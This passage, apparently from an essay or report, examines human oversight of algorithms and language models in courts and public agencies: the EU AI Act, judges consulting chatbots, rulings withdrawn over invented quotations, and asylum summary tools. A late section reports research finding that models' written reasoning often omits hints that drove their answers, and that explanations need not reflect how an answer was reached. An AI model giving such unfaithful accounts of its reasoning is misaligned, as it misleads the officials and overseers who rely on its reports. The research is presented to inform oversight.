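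The experiments partly support his first claim. Most of the bail judges failed to improve on the algorithm, and the Wisconsin judge did not reliably reject its bad advice. But the call screeners did notice wrong scores, so the claim is too strong as a general rule. His second claim does not depend on reviewers always failing, because an agency that has never tested its reviewers has no evidence that they provide the protection it promises.

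Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm. Under this rule, the Austrian employment service would have had to produce results from its pilot.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, asylum, courts and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

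- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the rule disproportionate. The second check adds little if both people judge the same blurred photograph. The Act also requires an authority that uses a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

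These duties go further than the warnings in Wisconsin, and the requirement to understand the system's limits would have helped the German caseworkers who use dialect reports. But overseers who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and Article 14 does not specify what share of errors they should catch. A regulator could still read "effectively" as requiring evidence.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the kinds of use listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

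Authorities could use the extra time to test their reviewers. They could take a set of closed cases, replace some of the outputs with wrong ones, and count how many wrong outputs caseworkers rejected and how many correct ones they overturned. This would give c and f for translations, face matches and other outputs with a known right answer. Reviewers of risk scores would be harder to test, but an authority could at least check whether they notice a score calculated from another person's file.

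## Language models in courts and government offices

Judges and caseworkers have used language models to find out what a word means, what earlier courts decided, and what an asylum seeker said in an interview. Unlike a risk score, which is a single number, the output is whole paragraphs. An official may be able to check one sentence in a minute, another only by reading a long file, and a third not at all.

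### Asking chatbots what a word means

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, set a trampoline into the ground in a client's garden, and a child was later injured on it. When her family sued, Snell's insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping, so the case seemed to depend on whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against him without answering that question, because he had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

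Judge Kevin Newsom agreed but wrote a separate opinion about the question the court had avoided. He thinks judges should normally give legal words their ordinary meaning, but he could not determine from dictionaries whether installing the trampoline counted as landscaping. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and got a definition that covered paths, fences and water features as well as plants. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it could be, and Google's chatbot also answered yes.

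Newsom proposed that judges consider using chatbots alongside dictionaries. The models are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing, account for context and cost little to use. A judge can also publish the question and the answer, while judges who choose one dictionary definition over another often don't explain why. He acknowledged that chatbots produce fabricated information, that they may underrepresent people whose speech rarely reaches the internet, and that lawyers could try different prompts until they got the answer they wanted.

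Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" someone. The court upheld the longer sentence because of its earlier rulings. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily meant. The thirty answers differed in wording, but all described holding someone back by bodily contact or with some device, which pointing a gun does not do.

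The differences among the thirty answers are less reassuring than Newsom came to believe. They worried him at first, but he then reasoned that ordinary people also describe the same idea in different words. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the company lowered it, the thirty answers would become much more alike, but English speakers would differ as much as before. Ten answers from one model are also hardly better than one for guarding against the model's own errors, because the answers tend to share them, just as the followers of Goldman's guru repeat the guru's mistakes.

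Newsom could not check whether the chatbot's answers were right, because lawyers disagree about what would make them right. A survey could show how many people would call the trampoline landscaping, and a search of a large collection of texts could show how writers use the word. Some lawyers would instead ask what a person buying insurance would expect the policy to cover. These methods can give different results, so nobody can calculate the chatbot's error rate without first choosing one. Volokh's translation contest has less of this problem, since bilingual people usually agree on whether a translation reverses what a witness said.

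In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that the method's results must be consistent enough to trust and must measure what judges mean by ordinary meaning. They think the method fails to meet either requirement. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi found that answers to legal questions depended heavily on the phrasing of the prompt, the choice of model and how the researcher processed the output. He warned that a judge could pick whichever result suited her.

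*Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, compared language models' answers with human judgements. Changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Newer models may be more consistent, but a model that always gives the same answer could still disagree with ordinary speakers.

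A defender of Newsom can reply that dictionaries are no better, since a judge can also pick the one that suits him and nobody has measured their error rate either. This is a fair defence of the modest use he proposed, especially as the chatbots' answers decided neither case. A court that wanted to give such answers more weight could choose the models and questions before seeing any answers, try several wordings, and publish every result. The parties could then run the same questions themselves. This would prevent cherry-picking, but the court would still have to explain what the answers were evidence of.

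### Two federal orders withdrawn in July 2025

It is much easier to check whether an earlier court wrote a particular sentence. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the opinion attributed false quotations to the defendants and to earlier court decisions, and said judges had refused to dismiss certain lawsuits that they had in fact dismissed. In a letter to Neals, Senator Chuck Grassley noted, for example, that the opinion quoted CorMedix as having "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source contained no such statement.

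In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the problems, and Wingate replaced the order three days later. He described the errors as "clerical".

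In October, both judges explained what had happened. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, against the rules of both his chambers and the school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to draft the order from public documents in the case. Both chambers normally review drafts several times, including a check of the citations, but in each case staff had published an early draft without these reviews.

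Unlike Newsom, these officials could have found the right answers. A clerk can look up a case in minutes and see whether it contains the quotation and which side won. She can compare the names in an order with the names on the court file. Neither task requires her to know how ChatGPT works. Opposing lawyers made similar checks and found the errors within weeks or days.

In their letters, the judges accepted part of the claim that a chatbot is merely a tool. Neals called the release of the draft "human error", and Wingate blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Neither blamed the software company. But the claim assumes that the person using the tool also makes the decision, which was not the case here. The intern and the clerk knew where the text had come from, but the orders carried the judges' authority, and at least the New Jersey judge had not been told. A judge who thinks she is reading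 an intern's research will look for an intern's mistakes, such as a missed case, and may not suspect that a quotation is invented.

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and the final draft comes with a printed copy of each case it cites. That should catch invented cases, and invented quotations too if somebody reads the printouts. It would not catch a relevant case the model left out, or a party who did not belong in the lawsuit. Neals turned his spoken ban on generative AI into a written one. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts would gain more by embracing the technology. Staff who break a ban also have a reason to hide what they did, as the intern had.

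Courts cannot count on the opposing side to notice a false citation. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) describes a Stanford conference where panelists said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. These litigants may not know how to find a case that an order cites. Speakers also described *Campos v. Munoz* (2026), in which a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations the parties had supplied. If a judge relies on the lawyers to verify the law and the lawyers rely on a chatbot, nobody has read the cases.

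### Summaries of asylum interviews

British asylum caseworkers have a harder checking task. The Home Office tested a tool that uses a language model to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview, with references to the relevant passages. A caseworker reads the summary and decides the claim. The department also tested a tool that searches its guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries.

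The Home Office published the results in April 2025 in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. The summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case, and the search tool saved 37. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the pilot. This was sensible, but it means the pilot cannot show how many of the faulty summaries caseworkers would have recognised on their own.

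In 1,000 cases, the tool would save about 383 hours at the pilot's rate and produce about 90 faulty summaries. Caseworkers could find more of these by comparing each summary with the transcript, but a check that took 23 minutes per case would use up all the time saved. The tool is therefore worth having only if a quicker check works well enough, or if the department accepts some errors that a full comparison would reveal.

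References to the transcript make some claims in a summary quick to check. If the summary says that soldiers detained the applicant twice, the caseworker can read the cited answers. If the applicant described a third detention and the summary leaves it out, no reference leads to it. The caseworker can find the omission only by reading the transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Omissions matter in asylum cases because officials often judge whether a story is true by comparing its details. An applicant who mentions the third detention again at an appeal may seem to have just invented it.

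Many applicants speak through an interpreter, so the transcript may itself contain errors, and a summary will repeat any mistranslation in it. The Home Office could reduce the risk by giving the applicant both the summary and the transcript and asking what is missing. She knows her story better than anyone else and, unlike the caseworker, has a strong reason to read every line.

When the results came out, ministers presented the tools as a way to decide claims faster and said that caseworkers would still make the decisions. Wider use makes the 9 percent figure more important. The department would need to measure it again after each change to the model, and count omissions separately from false statements. It should also test whether its caseworkers catch planted errors.

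### How many judges use these models

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in the courts they studied. They excluded the Supreme Court. In December 2025, 112 judges replied:

| | Share of judges who answered |
|---|---|
| Had used at least one listed AI tool in their work | 61.6% |
| Used one daily or weekly | 22.4% |
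| Had used AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Had used AI to review documents | 15.5% |
| Said their court administration had not offered AI training | 45.5% |
| Formally prohibited AI in their chambers | 20.4% |
| Had no official policy | 24.1% |

The random sample is a strength, but more than three-quarters of the judges in it did not reply. The true share of AI users in the sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if none of those judges had used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are embarrassed about using AI, or have no interest in it, may have ignored the survey. Only six appeals judges answered, so the survey provides almost no evidence about judges like Newsom. Overley (2026) reported in May on a separate survey by the judiciary that had reached nearly 1,000 judges.

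The figures also depend on what counts as using AI. Jaitley and colleagues included the AI research features in Westlaw and Lexis, two legal databases, and judges used such specialised products more than general chatbots. Neals's ban on generative AI does not seem to cover all such tools, because he distinguishes drafting with a chatbot from using ordinary research tools with AI built in. His citation checker contains some AI, although his clerks have to verify its work. A judge who bans generative AI in chambers could therefore still count as an AI user in the survey.

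Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, a frequent user of AI who co-wrote the survey, gives court filings to an AI tool to produce a timeline of the case. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided who should win. The law professor Eric Posner objected that judges "can't gamble" with a technology known to invent things. Rodriguez's practice partly meets that objection, because a judge who knows the field and has read the filings can recognise many errors. It is a less reassuring model for a judge who has 100 cases to hear that morning and little time to check the output.

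### What the guidance asks of judges

The American federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it to Grassley, the guidance warns judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything the AI produces, and both they and whoever approved the use are accountable for the result. Courts are left to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

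An instruction to verify everything is clear for citations. For a summary, it means reading the original, and there is no agreed way to verify the ordinary meaning of a word. Guidance would be easier to follow if it sorted tasks by how a judge can check them. For example, InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report, says that the Ninth Circuit uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. A clerk can compare that text with the handwriting. The article also says that the judiciary's AI task force has made 30 recommendations and expects to produce more within a year.

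California's Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2025) recommended a court rule and a standard on generative AI in court work, to take effect that September. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) says that AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions and promises robust testing. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes that the American judiciary run its own secure system where judges could test the most advanced models and learn where they fail before relying on them in a case.

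There is still little evidence about how such tools affect officials' work, and much of it concerns time rather than accuracy. The UK's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade watched some staff do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

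In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave a language model a simulated war crimes appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges had tended to do the opposite. Because the experiment tested the model in place of a judge, it does not show whether a judge who consults the model would notice its mistakes.

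### Freiman's third category

A chatbot answers in sentences, as a witness does, but does not vouch for its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief based on such an answer is more like one based on an instrument or one based on testimony. Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that it fits neither category.

Accounts of instruments, such as Sosa's, explain why a person may believe a reading. Freiman thinks they concentrate on signs and indicators and neglect what a sentence claims. Theories of testimony do deal with sentences, but he finds that they generally assume three things about the speaker:

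- she intends to tell the listener something
- others can judge her as rational and responsible, and blame her if she is wrong
- the listener can trust her, and she can betray that trust.

On the usual view, a chatbot meets none of these conditions. If it gives false information, people blame the programmer or the user. Yet people do learn things from machines that speak. Freiman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls a recorded train announcement "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger can learn the time of a train from it.

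Freiman first called beliefs formed from such outputs "technology-based", and now calls the outputs themselves "AI-testimony". An output qualifies if it states something, a machine generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and it seems to the listener like something a person would say. The term lets people discuss the content of an answer without pretending that the machine has intentions. It also keeps responsibility with the people behind the machine.

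Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman's original category was only a rough sketch, because Freiman had not said when a technology-based belief is justified. Ian Bell similarly thinks the concept of AI-testimony does little to answer the questions that matter. An official can know that a summary is AI-testimony and still not know whether to believe it.

The second condition also causes trouble in government. The intern in New Jersey put ChatGPT's research into a draft for the judge. The intern received the research as AI-testimony, but anyone who read the draft would have taken it for a person's work. Readers who did not know where the false quotations came from were more likely to be misled by them than the intern was.

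### Iizuka's alternative

Iizuka classifies a belief formed from a chatbot's output by how the user treats that output. A user who takes an answer at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets the answer and draws her own conclusion treats the chatbot as an instrument. People already interpret clocks this way. If a clock shows six seconds past 1:55, a sensible person believes that it is about 1:55, so the clock's small error does no harm.

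The distinction fits the three uses well. In *Deleon*, Newsom treated thirty answers as data about how people use a phrase. The New Jersey draft repeated ChatGPT's output about earlier cases. A caseworker can use a summary either way, by accepting it or by using it to find passages in the transcript.

Iizuka also uses a simple model to show how a source that is often wrong can still be useful. Suppose that a chatbot's statements are true with probability a, and that the user judges a statement correctly, whether it is true or false, with probability b. She believes the ones she judges true and ignores the rest. The chance that a statement she believes is true is:

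ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

| User's chance of judging correctly (b) | Chatbot right 60% of the time | Chatbot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A user who can only guess which outputs are right gains nothing from filtering them. A clerk who looks up every quotation is close to the bottom row of the table, even with a poor chatbot. When the question is the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", people have to agree on the right answer before they can fill in either number.

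In the model, the user recognises falsehoods as well as she recognises truths, but fluent writing may make that unlikely. If she believes 95 percent of true statements but also 60 percent of false ones, and the chatbot is right 60 percent of the time, only about 70 percent of what she believes will be true. Iizuka acknowledges that people may fail to apply the right filters because they unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person.

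His classification describes what a user does, not whether she should do it. An official may sincerely say that she treats the chatbot as an instrument and still copy its answer into a decision. Others will also find it hard to observe her attitude. A person who loses a case needs to know which statements the official checked and what she checked them against. The official can record this regardless of what she thinks a chatbot is.

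### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An official who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it to explain, but the explanation is another output and may not describe how the model reached the first one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, and when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

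Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can support an answer without disclosing what prompted it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

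METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, qualified this result in August 2025. It found that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide when the model cannot do the task without it. But an official's question may be easy enough that the model doesn't need written reasoning, as when a remark in a file hints at the expected decision. Companies have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, so an authority would have to test the model it uses.

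Stewart's method of altering a case and running it again would work here too. If a model's explanation cites two dates as the reason an applicant's account is inconsistent, but correcting them does not change the conclusion, the dates were probably not the whole reason. The tester can also change something the explanation does not mention, such as the applicant's nationality, and see whether the conclusion changes.

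An explanation that fails this test can still contain a good argument, which a judge can check and adopt as her own. But she cannot tell the losing side that the explanation shows why the model answered as it did.

The same difficulty arises when a judge uses a model to write up a decision she has already made. The early adopters in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* drafted opinions with AI only after deciding the case independently. This keeps the decision with the judge, but the model has no information about what persuaded her unless she provides it. The draft may contain a better argument that she never considered. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would require her to give the reasons she acted on, so she should write those down before requesting a draft, then remove anything in the draft that played no part in her decision. If the model's argument convinces her, she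 needs to check it and reconsider the case before she signs.
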